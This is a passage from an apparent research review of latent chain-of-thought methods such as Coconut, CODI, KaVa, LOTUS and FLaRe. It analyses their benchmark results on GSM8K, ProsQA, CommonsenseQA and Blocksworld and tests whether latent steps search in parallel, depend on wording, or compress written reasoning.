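Written reasoning has the advantage on problems that require random sampling. Some quantities are hard to calculate exactly but easy to estimate from random trials, such as the number of ways to satisfy certain logical formulas. A model that writes its steps can choose tokens at random to run such trials. Latent steps of the kind Xu and Sato analyse are deterministic, so they give the same vectors every time. The proof again depends on the unproved assumption that efficient random methods can approximate some quantities that efficient deterministic methods cannot. None of the four benchmarks requires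 such an estimate, so this advantage does not explain any of their scores.

Xu and Sato used looped models in their experiments, which they found easier to train than Coconut. In tests of whether one node can reach another in a 32-node graph, a looped model was 95.8% accurate after four loops and 99.0% after six. Written reasoning was 88.2% accurate with 32 steps and 100% with 64. These results fit the theory, but they are only weak evidence about Coconut because they come from looped models.

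### Sampling from latent steps on GSM8K

Cui and colleagues looked for parallel search in a fine-tuned GPT-2 working on GSM8K. They first had to change how Coconut is trained, because the standard version, when stopped after a few latent steps, often answered immediately instead of writing the remaining steps. Mixing examples from earlier training stages into later ones fixed this and raised accuracy from 34.1% to 41.1%.

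They then ran the improved model for one to five latent steps and had it write the rest of the solution 100 times, choosing tokens at random according to their probabilities. For comparison, a model wrote the same number of steps as text, always taking the most likely token, and then finished the solution 100 times with the same random sampling. If a vector holds several paths, the continuations from it should vary more than those from the written steps.

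They do. The table shows the average number of different next steps and final answers among the 100 continuations, with the figure for written steps after the slash. Pass@100 is the share of questions with at least one right answer among the 100, and the majority vote takes the most common answer.

| Steps before sampling | Next steps (latent / written) | Final answers (latent / written) | Pass@100 (latent / written) | Majority vote (latent / written) |
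|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.8 / 3.7 | 28.4 / 9.3 | 82.3% / 62.2% | 44.2% / 44.1% |
| 2 | 20.4 / 3.3 | 25.5 / 6.6 | 78.6% / 55.3% | 41.7% / 44.1% |
| 3 | 20.0 / 2.7 | 21.8 / 4.2 | 75.7% / 48.3% | 40.0% / 42.7% |
| 4 | 17.2 / 2.0 | 17.7 / 2.4 | 70.4% / 45.9% | 39.7% / 43.5% |
| 5 | 15.8 / 1.3 | 15.8 / 1.4 | 69.1% / 44.1% | 39.4% / 43.6% |

After latent steps, the right answer is more often among the 100 answers, but majority-vote accuracy is about the same after one step and lower after more. A vector that was merely vague could produce the same result by leading to many different answers, because with 16 to 28 different answers per question, some will be right by luck.

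The numbers also fall as the latent steps go on. The number of different next steps rises slightly and then drops, while the number of final answers drops from the start. In breadth-first search, the set of candidates can only grow or stay the same, because a path stays open once the search has found it. In Tom's question, the set grows from three nodes to seven to nine. Cui and colleagues infer from the drop that the model prunes, meaning that it discards some possibilities before following them to the end.

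Pruning contradicts the construction by Zhu and colleagues, in which nothing leaves the mixture. It fits better with Hao and colleagues' description of Coconut as gradually eliminating wrong paths. But it doesn't show that the model was searching, because fewer reasonable steps remain near the end of a maths problem, and a model following a single path would also become more certain. The written continuations narrow in the same way.

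The comparison also puts written reasoning at a disadvantage because all 100 written continuations share the same opening steps. If the first equation is wrong, they all start from that mistake. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Rationale Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching for Distributional Continuous Latent Reasoning*, let GPT-2 write each solution from the beginning. In 512 attempts, it found the right answer at least once for 89.5% of GSM8K questions. Coconut, which ran its latent steps once and then sampled 512 answers, did so for 59.7%. One latent vector may therefore hold more possibilities than one written opening, but many complete written solutions cover far more. They also take more computation, at about 27 tokens each.

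Kim and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which training on several valid solutions to each problem helped neither Coconut nor CODI. This is another difficulty for the view, because such training should help if a vector can hold several solution paths.

### A test that needs several open paths

ProsQA can't show whether latent steps search several paths at once, because a model can do well on it without searching. Its graphs contain cues to the answer, and versions of Coconut without latent steps score nearly as high. A better test would be one that a model could solve only by tracking several paths at once.

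*MUX* (Suleymanzade, Gozeten and colleagues, 2026) comes close with two number puzzles. In the first, the model has to put a plus or minus sign in front of each whole number in a list to get the smallest total that is not negative. For 2, 3 and 4, the right answer is 1, from 2 + 3 − 4. A solver that always stays as close to zero as it can would miss this, going from 2 to 2 − 3 = −1 and then to −1 + 4 = 3. To find the right answer, it has to keep 5 as a possible total after the second number, even though −1 is closer to zero. The second puzzle gives five numbers from 1 to 5 and asks whether adding, subtracting or multiplying them from left to right can make 24, with up to 81 ways to combine them.

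Suleymanzade and colleagues allow only as many latent steps as the puzzle has levels, so a model that follows one path per step can't check every path.

| | Smallest sum | Make 24 |
|---|---|---|
| No-CoT | 68.4% | 74.4% |
| Explicit CoT | 84.6% | 84.3% |
| Coconut | 92.8% | 78.6% |
| MUX | 99.6% | 88.7% |

Coconut beats written reasoning by 8.2 points on the first puzzle but loses by 5.7 on the second, even though both require search. MUX, which trains each latent vector to represent a weighted mixture of tokens, wins on both. Its scores show that latent steps can support this kind of search when the training encourages mixtures, but not that Coconut's ordinary curriculum produces it.

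The no-CoT scores are also high for puzzles that are supposed to need many open paths. Guessing on a yes-or-no question scores 50%, but a model that answers at once still gets 74.4% on the second puzzle. Either many of the puzzles have an easier solution, or the layers do much of the search before any latent step begins. A decisive test would need puzzles on which answering at once is no better than guessing, and a written baseline allowed to list every open path. It would also need to change the vectors directly. If deleting the weight on the correct branch makes the model fail, while deleting the weight on a wrong branch does not, the model was using the paths it held.

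## The view that a task's wording decides how latent models fare

If latent steps search several paths at once, they should do well on Blocksworld, where a solver usually has several legal moves to choose from. Hwang and colleagues ran GPT-2 on all four benchmarks, so their results can be used to test this. On Blocksworld, Coconut solved 37.9% of the problems, compared with 36.8% for no-CoT and 84.3% for explicit CoT, so it gained almost nothing from its latent steps.

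Hwang and colleagues explain differences between the tests partly by their language. They argue that a latent model needs different training for traces with varied wording than for traces that repeat a few fixed patterns. They drew this idea from their experiments with sentence embeddings.

### Two ways to turn a step into a vector

Hwang and colleagues use GPT-2 as both an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns text into one vector, the last hidden state at the final token, and the decoder generates text from that vector.

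For a semantic embedding, the encoder turns a single step into a vector, and the decoder has to reproduce the step from that vector. In the problem about John's lawn, "12 / 4 = 3" is both the encoder's input and the decoder's target output. The encoder doesn't receive the question or the other steps, so the vector holds the step's content but not its place in the solution.

For a contextual embedding, the encoder reads the question and all the steps so far, and the decoder has to write the next one, so the vector has to contain a prediction of that step. For the same step, the encoder reads the problem, "4 − 2 = 2" and "2 / 0.5 = 4", and the decoder again has to write "12 / 4 = 3".

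Hwang and colleagues also trained a version of the contextual embedding with an extra loss, called a contrastive term. Write c for the contextual embedding that predicts a step, s for the semantic embedding of that same step, and s₁, s₂, … for the semantic embeddings of all the steps in the training batch. The extra loss is:

L = −log [ exp(sim(c, s)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(c, sⱼ)/τ) ]

Here sim measures how similar two vectors are, and τ is a constant that sets how much small differences in similarity count. The loss is low when c is much closer to s than to the embeddings of the other steps, so minimizing it ties each prediction to the meaning of the step it predicts.

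The semantic embeddings preserve the text almost perfectly. The decoder reproduced 98.5% of the steps exactly on GSM8K and CommonsenseQA, and all of them on ProsQA and Blocksworld. To test the contextual embeddings, Hwang and colleagues had the model write a step from its vector, add the text to the input and encode everything again, until it reached an answer:

| Accuracy (%) | ProsQA | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K | Blocksworld |
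|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 80.2 | 33.8 | 42.0 | 89.9 |
| Contextual, anchored | 75.3 | 35.1 | 42.1 | 90.1 |
| Explicit CoT | 77.5 | 35.7 | 43.4 | 84.3 |

Anchoring helps slightly on CommonsenseQA, hurts on ProsQA and makes almost no difference on the other two. Hwang and colleagues give three reasons:

- CommonsenseQA rationales can express the same idea in many ways, so tying each vector to a sentence's meaning reduces irrelevant variation.
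- ProsQA requires the model to keep track of several states at once, and a single target sentence per step gets in the way of that.
- GSM8K and Blocksworld are "highly symbolic and lexically sparse". Their steps already correspond to clear, distinct vectors, which leaves anchoring little to improve.

### Reasoning with the vectors

In their main experiment, Hwang and colleagues trained another model to reason with these embeddings. It takes the question as ordinary tokens and each earlier step as a single vector, and it predicts the vector for the next step. A frozen copy of the decoder then converts the prediction into text, and its errors in producing the correct step supply the training signal. They chose this over measuring the distance from a target vector because a problem often has several valid next steps, and a distance measure would reward an average of them.

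This stage has its own contrastive term, which pulls each predicted vector towards the embedding of the correct step. Every variant uses this term, so the anchored and unanchored models differ only in how Hwang and colleagues built the embeddings.

Each model ran with both language-level inference, which converts each predicted vector into words before the next step, and latent-level inference, which passes the vector directly to the next step. A mixed variant took semantic embeddings as input and predicted contextual ones.

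| Accuracy (%) | ProsQA | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K | Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-CoT | 76.7 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 36.8 |
| Explicit CoT | 77.5 | 35.7 | 43.4 | 84.3 |
| Coconut | 97.0 | 34.0 | 34.1 | 37.9 |
| **Language-level inference** | | | | |
| Semantic | 83.6 | 28.5 | 38.9 | 32.9 |
| Contextual | 91.4 | 35.2 | 39.0 | 70.0 |
| Contextual, anchored | 79.8 | 40.3 | 37.1 | 76.3 |
| Semantic in, contextual out | 83.8 | 34.9 | 40.3 | 67.1 |
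| **Latent-level inference** | | | | |
| Semantic | 86.0 | 27.5 | 29.6 | 30.8 |
| Contextual | 92.6 | 37.0 | 37.4 | 70.5 |
| Contextual, anchored | 81.6 | 35.5 | 38.3 | 80.8 |
| Semantic in, contextual out | 85.4 | 33.6 | 29.3 | 52.4 |

The three ProsQA baseline scores are identical to those Hao and colleagues published, so they probably come from that paper. Hwang and colleagues report the checkpoint with the best test-set score for each model they trained, which makes those scores somewhat too high.

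A task's wording doesn't predict how well Coconut does. Coconut achieves 86% of the gain from no-CoT to explicit CoT on CommonsenseQA, 62% on GSM8K and 2% on Blocksworld. (On ProsQA, explicit CoT gains only 0.8 points over no-CoT, so the percentage is meaningless.) The results on GSM8K and Blocksworld differ widely even though both tasks count as lexically sparse.

ProsQA also counts against this view. Its traces fit invented nouns into a fixed sentence, "Every X is a Y", which makes them about as repetitive as the block moves in Blocksworld. Yet Coconut beats explicit CoT by 19.5 points on ProsQA and loses to it by 46.4 points on Blocksworld, so variety of wording doesn't explain the difference.

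### Anchoring in the main experiment

Hwang and colleagues based their explanation on the first experiment. The main experiment allows two more tests of it, because it includes anchored and unanchored versions in both inference modes. The table shows how many points anchoring added or removed.

| | Predicted effect | First experiment | Language-level | Latent-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProsQA | loss | −4.9 | −11.6 | −11.0 |
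| CommonsenseQA | gain | +1.3 | +5.1 | −1.5 |
| GSM8K | little change | +0.1 | −1.9 | +0.9 |
| Blocksworld | little change | +0.2 | +6.3 | +10.3 |

The results support the prediction for ProsQA well. Anchoring lowers the score every time, and by more in the main experiment than in the first. The results are also consistent with the GSM8K prediction, since every change is smaller than two points.

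On CommonsenseQA, anchoring helps when the model turns each step into a sentence. When the model passes vectors on instead, which is the case that matters most for latent reasoning, the score is lower with anchoring by about nine questions out of 611, a difference that could easily be chance. Even so, if anchoring helped most on varied language, it should have produced a gain in this case.

On Blocksworld, anchoring produced the largest gain in the table, from 70.5% to 80.8%, contrary to the prediction that it would add little. The language-level gain is also larger on Blocksworld than on CommonsenseQA.

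State tracking doesn't explain the difference between ProsQA and Blocksworld either. A Blocksworld solver must track the positions of seven blocks, and many problems have several equally good next moves. If a single target sentence harms a model that must track several things, anchoring should have hurt on Blocksworld as it did on ProsQA.

One possible reason for the gain is that the main model receives each earlier move only as a vector. In the first experiment, it still received the earlier moves as text, and anchoring made no difference. Without the text, a vector that stays closer to the sentence it replaces may be more useful. But this can't fully explain the gain, because the purely semantic embeddings, which preserve every Blocksworld sentence exactly, score below no-CoT.

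In language-level inference, the mixed variant reads the same kind of semantic vector as the purely semantic model but predicts contextual ones, and it scores 67.1% compared with 32.9%. The purely semantic model's failure therefore evidently comes from predicting semantic vectors rather than from using them as input. Both kinds of vector stand for the same block moves in the same fixed wording, so the 34-point difference has to come from something other than the wording.

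### Does putting steps into words help?

Hwang and colleagues also find that latent-level inference does better on logic and planning, while language-level inference does modestly better on common sense (by 3.3 points on CommonsenseQA) and mathematics (by 0.7 points on GSM8K). They suggest that explicit language helps to ground the reasoning.

The 0.7-point gap is between the contextual model's 39.0% in language-level inference and the anchored model's 38.3% in latent-level inference. But the mixed variant scored 40.3% in language-level inference. If it is included, the gap between the best models is 2.0 points. The CommonsenseQA comparison did use the best score in each mode.

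Comparing the best scores also hides the effect of the inference mode, because the winners may be different models. With the same parameters in both modes, passing vectors on changes the score as follows:

| Latent-level minus language-level | ProsQA | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K | Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | +2.4 | −1.0 | −9.3 | −2.1 |
| Contextual | +1.2 | +1.8 | −1.6 | +0.5 |
| Contextual, anchored | +1.8 | −4.8 | +1.2 | +4.5 |
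| Semantic in, contextual out | +1.6 | −1.3 | −11.0 | −14.7 |

The result is the same for all four models only on ProsQA. On the other tests, the effect depends on the embedding. The large losses in the last row probably occur because the mixed model receives its own contextual vectors as input in latent-level inference, although it was trained on semantic ones.

The best sentence models score 3.1 points below explicit CoT on GSM8K and 3.5 below it on Blocksworld. To explain these gaps, Hwang and colleagues suggest that mathematics and planning need more precision than continuous vectors can easily preserve. They report that adding noise to the vectors does more damage on GSM8K than on CommonsenseQA. This explanation groups the tests in the same way as the one based on wording, with GSM8K and Blocksworld together, so we can't use the four scores to decide between them.

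Four benchmarks are far too few to separate the effect of wording from the many other ways in which they differ. CommonsenseQA is the only one with freely worded traces, but it is also the only one where a step can be loosely right, where there is a fixed list of five options, or where the task relies heavily on outside knowledge. Blocksworld has the longest traces and some of the most repetitive. The average question length ranges from 39 tokens on CommonsenseQA to 357 on ProsQA.

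### Changing the wording alone

A better experiment would keep the questions, answers and base model the same and rewrite only the traces. GSM8K-Aug nearly allows this, because its second version, GSM8K-Aug-NL, puts the same equations into English sentences.

If varied wording makes latent reasoning harder, a latent model should fall further behind explicit CoT when both train on the English version. The explicit CoT score is necessary for comparison because English traces may also be harder for a model that writes them. The no-CoT baseline is a useful check because it trains without traces and should score the same on both versions.

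Shen and colleagues trained GPT-2 on both versions. In *KaVa*, Kuzina, Whatmough and colleagues (2025) did the same with three newer models, but copied some of the scores for the 1-billion-parameter Llama from earlier papers. A model that writes out its steps stores two vectors, a key and a value, for each token in every attention head. The KaVa method selects a small set of these vectors and trains the latent steps to match them. The GPT-2 scores below are from Shen and colleagues, and the rest are from the comparison in *KaVa*.

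| Base model | Method | Equation traces (%) | English traces (%) | Gap to explicit CoT, equations | Gap to explicit CoT, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Explicit CoT | 44.1 | 34.8 | | |
| | iCoT | 30.1 | 3.2 | −14.0 | −31.6 |
| | CODI | 43.7 | 35.3 | −0.4 | +0.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | Explicit CoT | 50.6 | 48.5 | | |
| | CODI | 37.5 | 20.2 | −13.1 | −28.3 |
| | KaVa | 46.9 | 44.4 | −3.7 | −4.1 |
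| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Explicit CoT | 61.6 | 53.2 | | |
| | Coconut | 45.3 | 27.2 | −16.3 | −26.0 |
| | CODI | 55.6 | 49.7 | −6.0 | −3.5 |
| | KaVa | 56.5 | 55.7 | −5.1 | +2.5 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Explicit CoT | 73.2 | 68.4 | | |
| | CODI | 61.0 | 55.9 | −12.2 | −12.5 |
| | KaVa | 65.7 | 60.0 | −7.5 | −8.4 |

Every model in the table does worse with English traces, including those that write out their steps. Shen and colleagues think the extra words act as noise and make the traces harder to imitate. A latent model's lower score on the English version is therefore not evidence of a weakness in latent reasoning.

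The gaps show no consistent effect of wording. CODI's gap disappears with GPT-2, doubles with Qwen, shrinks with the smaller Llama and stays the same with the larger one. The smaller Llama's two no-CoT scores, 30.9% and 33.1%, suggest how much of this may be noise. The traces can't have caused that difference, because the first score was copied from an earlier paper and the second came from a new run. Changes of two or three points in the gap therefore mean little, but the changes for iCoT, Coconut and CODI with Qwen are much larger.

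Coconut's result also depends on the base model. When Cui and colleagues trained it with GPT-2, its accuracy fell from 34.1% with equations to 24.9% with English. That 9.2-point loss is almost the same as the 9.3 points explicit CoT lost in Shen and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment. With the 1-billion-parameter Llama, Coconut lost 18.1 points and ended up below no-CoT, while explicit CoT lost 8.4 points.

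The training schedule also affects accuracy. When Cui and colleagues mixed examples from earlier stages into later ones, Coconut with GPT-2 scored 33.5% on the English version, recovering nearly all of the accuracy lost from the change of wording. With the standard schedule, it had scored 34.1% on the version with equations.

*Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) found almost no gap between latent and explicit CoT, whether the traces were written as equations or in English. Its method, LOTUS, adds 150 latent positions to the 3-billion-parameter Llama, processes them together in repeated passes through the model, and trains each position to predict a particular token of the trace. LOTUS scored 70.0% with equations and 68.1% with English, compared with 71.5% and 68.4% for explicit CoT. These results show that English traces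 are not in themselves an obstacle to latent computation, but because LOTUS is a looped model, they don't show how Coconut would perform with better training.

### Anchoring on English traces

Adding Hwang and colleagues' contrastive term to models trained on each version of GSM8K-Aug would test their explanation most directly. If their explanation is right, the term should help more with English traces than with equations. They trained only on equations, but other methods give latent steps a similar kind of target.

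SIM-CoT is the closest, because it requires each latent vector to hold enough information for a separate decoder to write the corresponding step. *Training Continuous Chain of Thought Models* (Yerram, He and Choi, 2026) compared it with plain CODI on the 1-billion-parameter Llama. SIM-CoT scored slightly higher than CODI with the sparse wording of equations (54.0% against 53.0%) but lower with the more varied wording of English (44.4% against 47.8%), which is the reverse of the prediction.

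KaVa uses the same parallel latent steps as an earlier method, PCCoT, and Fan and colleagues describe the two as differing only in supervision. KaVa's extra targets add 26.4 points with equations and 25.3 with English on Qwen, 3.2 and 5.0 on the smaller Llama, and 11.0 and 12.4 on the larger one. More guidance for each latent step therefore helps about equally with either wording. These targets don't correspond to whole sentences, though, so this is weaker evidence about anchoring than the SIM-CoT result.

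Yerram and colleagues also looked at where models go wrong when they learn from English traces. Their method, C-MTP, replaces each group of a few tokens in a trace with the average of their embeddings, and trains the model to predict which tokens make up the next average. Because the model predicts actual tokens, its errors are visible. They occur mainly inside mathematical expressions, especially where a boundary between groups splits an expression, and one wrong number then causes errors in the steps after it.

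The averaged vectors hold most of the information needed to answer. When Yerram and colleagues gave the model the whole correct English trace as averaged vectors, so that it had to produce only the answer, it scored about 95% with two tokens per vector and 88% with four. On CommonsenseQA, where the traces are all prose, putting more tokens into each vector did not severely hurt performance. Yerram and colleagues conclude that errors spread mainly through tokens that have to be exact. If that is right, the numbers in an English trace are harder for a latent model than the varied wording.

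### What the two versions leave uncontrolled

English traces are longer as well as more varied. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, GPT-2 wrote an average of 25 tokens per solution after training on equations and 62 after training on English. CODI has six latent steps either way, so each step replaces about four tokens of equations or ten of English. A larger gap on the English version could therefore come from this compression rather than the wording.

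Yerram and colleagues' third set of traces suggests that length matters. They had Llama write its own, wordier solutions to GSM8K-Aug problems and kept the correct ones for training. After training on these, explicit CoT used about 174 tokens per solution and scored 44.0%, while the best version of CODI scored 28.4%. CODI's gap to explicit CoT fell from 8.9 points with equations to 5.9 with short English sentences, then rose to 15.6 with these long solutions. The third set covers only problems that Llama could already solve, so length may not be the only reason the gap widened.

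Kim and colleagues also use both versions of GSM8K-Aug, but they train GPT-2 on equations and a 1.7-billion-parameter model on English, so any difference in their results could come from the wording or the base model.

A cleaner experiment would use two English versions with the same numbers, step order and token count. One would put every calculation into the same template, such as "Dividing 2 by 0.5 gives 4." The other would vary the phrasing from one problem to the next, as in "It takes 4 months, since 2 / 0.5 = 4." If a latent model fell further behind explicit CoT on the varied version, and anchoring closed the extra gap, wording would have an effect of its own.

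## The view that latent reasoning is compressed chain-of-thought

On GSM8K, Coconut with GPT-2 scores 34.1%, compared with 42.9% for explicit CoT. Some researchers attribute this gap to training. They think a latent step is a shorter encoding of a written one, so the model does much the same arithmetic but keeps the results in a few vectors instead of about 26 tokens of text. If they are right, better training should raise latent models to about the accuracy of explicit CoT, though not far above it, and the written steps should be recoverable from the vectors.

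Shen and colleagues describe CODI as compressing chain-of-thought into a continuous space. Cui and colleagues came to a similar view after looking for parallel search in Coconut, and suggest that Coconut may mainly reduce the number of steps the model has to generate. As a reason to expect compression to work, Kuzina and colleagues cite a method that discards 70–90% of the vectors a model stores while it writes out a maths solution, with almost no loss of accuracy.

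### GSM8K scores by method

Each cell gives the latent model's accuracy, followed by the accuracy of explicit CoT with the same base model, as reported in the same paper. All the models were trained on equation traces.

| Accuracy (%), latent / explicit CoT | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Llama 3.2, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 34.1 / 42.9 | 33.2 / 58.4 | |
| Coconut with mixed stages | 41.1 / 43.6 | 39.7 / 61.7 | |
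| CODI | 43.7 / 44.1 | 55.6 / 61.6 | 61.0 / 73.2 |
| SIM-CoT | 44.8 / 42.7 | 56.1 / 58.4 | 62.3 / 71.5 |
| PCCoT | | 53.4 / 61.6 | 54.7 / 73.2 |
| KaVa | | 56.5 / 61.6 | 65.7 / 73.2 |
| LOTUS | 44.1 / 42.7 | 57.3 / 58.4 | 70.0 / 71.5 |
| FLaRe | | 59.1 / 62.5 | 65.2 / 72.4 |

The SIM-CoT scores are for the version built on Coconut with GPT-2 and on CODI with Llama.

Latent reasoning has caught up with explicit CoT on GPT-2, but on the 3-billion-parameter Llama only LOTUS comes within two points of it. Explicit CoT scores vary between papers, by up to four points for the smaller Llama, so some of the gaps depend on which paper's baseline is used. SIM-CoT with GPT-2 leads explicit CoT by 2.1 points in Wei and colleagues' own comparison, but would lead by only 0.7 against the 44.1% that Shen and colleagues measured for explicit CoT.

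### Repairing Coconut's training

The simplest evidence for a training problem is that Cui and colleagues improved Coconut with GPT-2 from 34.09% to 41.06% by mixing examples from earlier stages into later ones, without changing the model's design. At stage k, the share of examples from stage i is proportional to i + 1, so stage 3 draws 10% of its examples from stage 0, 20% from stage 1, 30% from stage 2 and 40% from stage 3 itself.

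This reduced the gap to their explicit CoT model, which scored 43.56%, from 9.5 points to 2.5. They think the later stages had been overwriting what the model learned in earlier ones. The same change helped the 1-billion-parameter Llama much less, raising its score from 37.0% to 39.7%, still 22 points behind explicit CoT. Forgetting between stages may explain most of Coconut's deficit with GPT-2, but it doesn't explain the deficit with Llama.

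Wei and colleagues found a second fault, a training collapse. When they had Coconut replace five written steps instead of three, accuracy sometimes fell to 12.5%, worse than answering directly. The average distance between the failed model's vectors was 4.2, compared with 28.3 in a model that trained successfully at the same length. The failed model's vectors decoded mostly to numbers and almost never to operators such as plus and minus.

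Since the same setup can succeed or fail, the collapse can't come from a fixed limit on what the vectors can hold. Wei and colleagues attribute it to the lack of a target for each latent step. After they added these targets, the average distance rose to 32.8 and training remained stable with up to 16 latent steps.

### Giving the latent steps better targets

CODI trains the model to match one target, the teacher's hidden states just before the answer. When Shen and colleagues removed the loss that ties the student to the teacher, GPT-2's accuracy fell from 43.7% to 24.5%, not far above the no-CoT baseline of 19.1%. The model still learned to write traces and still ran its latent steps, but what it learned on one task no longer carried over to the other.

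The content of the target also matters. Shen and colleagues leave the last written step out of the teacher's trace. For Carmen's puzzle question, the trace includes 10×3=30 and 5×8=40 but not 30+40=70. With the last step included, the teacher could copy 70 from the trace, and its hidden states would contain little reasoning for the student to learn. Keeping the last step lowered accuracy to 31.7%.

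SIM-CoT has a separate decoder write each step from its latent vector, so every step has a target. In Wei and colleagues' experiments with GPT-2, this added 8.2 points to Coconut but 0.6 to CODI, which already had some supervision. With the smaller Llama, it added 9.0 points to Coconut and 3.4 to CODI. As the compression view predicts, the method with weaker supervision gained more on both models.

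PCCoT mainly changes how the model computes its latent steps. It starts with 24 placeholder vectors and updates them together three times, with each update using the values from the one before. If it made as many updates as there are latent steps, it would be the same as CODI. Three updates take less time, but PCCoT scores 6.3 points below CODI with the larger Llama.

KaVa keeps PCCoT's updates and takes its targets from the teacher's stored key and value vectors. This is compression in a fairly literal sense, because KaVa selects only 24 of those vectors in each attention head, favouring the ones that the answer attends to most and that duplicate the others least. Different heads may keep different tokens, so a latent step no longer corresponds to any particular word.

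### LOTUS

LOTUS goes further and gives each of its 150 latent positions a single token as its target. With the Llama models, Fan and colleagues arrange the positions in six blocks of 25, one for each written step, and each repeated pass adds the previous results to the inputs. Write E for the starting vectors, f for one pass through the model and Hₜ for the vectors after t repeats:

H₀ = f(E)

Hₜ = f(E + Hₜ₋₁), for t = 1, …, 6

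After the last repeat, the training loss compares every position with its token in the trace. For Carmen's question, the first block has to produce the tokens of 10×3=30, the second 5×8=40 and the third 30+40=70. A second loss covers the answer. At test time, the model generates the answer from the vectors without turning them into text.

The third sum needs the results of the first two, but the model works on all three blocks at once. The repeats let later blocks use what earlier blocks have computed. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 14.6% when trained with two repeats, 52.6% with four and 70.0% with six.

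LOTUS comes closest to matching explicit CoT on English traces. With Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, it scores 68.13% and explicit CoT scores 68.41%, a gap smaller than the variation between training runs. Its reasoning takes 140.8 milliseconds per question, compared with 963.6 for explicit CoT, which makes it 6.9 times as fast. The baseline seems sound, because Kuzina and colleagues also report 68.4% for explicit CoT with this model and these traces.

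With equation traces, LOTUS scores 1.5 points below explicit CoT, and its thinking time is 133.0 milliseconds, compared with 338.8 for explicit CoT. LOTUS takes about as long as before, but the written traces are shorter, so the speed-up falls to 2.5 times. The explicit CoT score here, 71.5%, matches the score Wei and colleagues published. Kuzina and colleagues report 73.2%, which would widen the gap to 3.2 points.

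LOTUS is faster than explicit CoT even though its encoding is longer. It uses 150 positions for traces that average about 28 tokens, and it computes each position several times. It saves time because a graphics processor can handle all the positions in parallel, whereas written tokens must be generated one at a time. Fan and colleagues timed one question at a time, and the advantage might shrink on a server that already runs many questions in parallel.

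They also trained models with narrower blocks. Five positions per step, or 30 in total, reached 67.5%, but one position per step reached only 49.7%. The second result is a poor test of whether one vector can hold a step, because the loss then covers only the first token of each step, and the model loses most of its supervision as well as its space.

Another variant of LOTUS is harder to reconcile with the compression view. Fan and colleagues removed the loss on the trace and trained the latent positions only through the answer. Accuracy was still 63.3%, compared with 38.3% for no-CoT, so most of LOTUS's gain over no-CoT remains when the latent positions aren't trained to match written steps. The correct trace token ranked first at only 9.4% of positions in this variant, compared with 70.9% in the full model. The variant may still encode the steps in a form that this readout misses, and Llama's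 earlier training probably included many written solutions. But a latent model can evidently do well on GSM8K without vectors that decode to the expected trace.

### FLaRe

Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos (2026), in *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching*, separate compressing a solution from finding one. Their method, FLaRe, works in three steps:

1. An encoder turns an equation trace into eight vectors of 512 numbers each, and a decoder has to reconstruct the trace from them.
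2. Another model learns to produce such vectors from the question alone. It starts from random noise and removes the noise gradually, a technique called flow matching. In training, it sees a mixture z = (1 − t) × noise + t × code, with t between 0 and 1, and predicts the direction from the noise to the code.
3. The same model reads the finished vectors and generates the answer.

Compressing the reasoning traces was easier than inferring the compressed vectors from the question. In an early version with the 1-billion-parameter Llama, the eight vectors reconstructed 96.8% of unseen equation traces exactly, but the model answered only 47.1% of test questions correctly. With 32 vectors, reconstruction rose to 99.4% and accuracy fell to 25.4%. A more detailed code preserves the solution better, but the model also has to infer more from the question. English traces are harder to compress, and eight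 vectors reproduced fewer than half of them word for word.

FLaRe's second training stage uses new questions with answers but no traces. The model generates eight sets of vectors for each question, the decoder turns them into written solutions, and training continues on those that reach the right answer. This raised accuracy with the smaller Llama from 55.3% to 59.1%. When the decoder wrote out solutions from the same vectors, 62.6% were right, about the same as explicit CoT's 62.5%. The vectors may contain some correct solutions that the model fails to use, but the decoder is a larger model and might be correcting mistakes as it writes.

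Ouali and colleagues report that FLaRe, using two noise-removal steps, reaches 97% of explicit CoT's accuracy at 3.9 times its speed. In their main comparison for the smaller Llama, FLaRe scores 59.1% against explicit CoT's 62.5%, which is about 95% of its accuracy. They also trained FLaRe on solutions and questions beyond those in GSM8K-Aug, so its scores don't isolate the effect of the method.

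### Transfer to SVAMP and GSM-Hard

If latent models have learned to carry out the written steps, they should handle new problems about as well as explicit CoT does. Researchers usually check this on SVAMP and GSM-Hard, without further training. SVAMP has 1,000 simple problems, averaging 1.2 steps, with changes in wording and structure meant to catch models that rely on superficial cues. GSM-Hard keeps the GSM8K test problems but replaces many of the numbers with larger ones.

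| Llama 3.2, 3 billion: accuracy (%), latent / explicit CoT | SVAMP | GSM-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| SIM-CoT | 74.9 / 71.0 | 14.6 / 17.0 |
| KaVa | 72.7 / 78.0 | 15.2 / 21.6 |
| LOTUS | 75.7 / 71.0 | 16.0 / 17.0 |
| FLaRe | 66.2 / 73.4 | 15.2 / 20.8 |

On SVAMP, LOTUS beats its explicit CoT baseline by 4.7 points, while KaVa scores 5.3 points below its own. Most of this contrast comes from the baselines, which are 71.0% for LOTUS and 78.0% for KaVa with the same base model. The two latent models are only three points apart, and no latent model in the table would beat the 78.0% baseline.

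FLaRe does worst on SVAMP. Ouali and colleagues suggest this is likely because nearly half of SVAMP's questions contain numbers that the solution doesn't need, and such numbers are rare in GSM8K-Aug. FLaRe seems to handle them less well than the other methods, even though its GSM8K score is close to KaVa's.

On GSM-Hard, every latent model scores 1.0 to 6.4 points below explicit CoT. Large numbers are difficult for both kinds of model, and explicit CoT drops from over 70% on GSM8K to about 20%, so the test may measure arithmetic ability more than the effects of compression.

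With GPT-2, CODI scores slightly higher than explicit CoT on SVAMP (42.9% vs. 41.8%) and GSM-Hard (9.9% vs. 9.8%). Shen and colleagues think CODI memorizes less because its latent steps aren't trained to reproduce exact text.

### Recovering the trace from the vectors

Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested whether latent steps contain the written solution. They listed the ten highest-scoring tokens for each latent vector, then searched these lists backwards from the answer. They counted a trace as found if every step's operands and result were present, with the operands appearing before the result. They ignored operators, which the vectors rarely contain.

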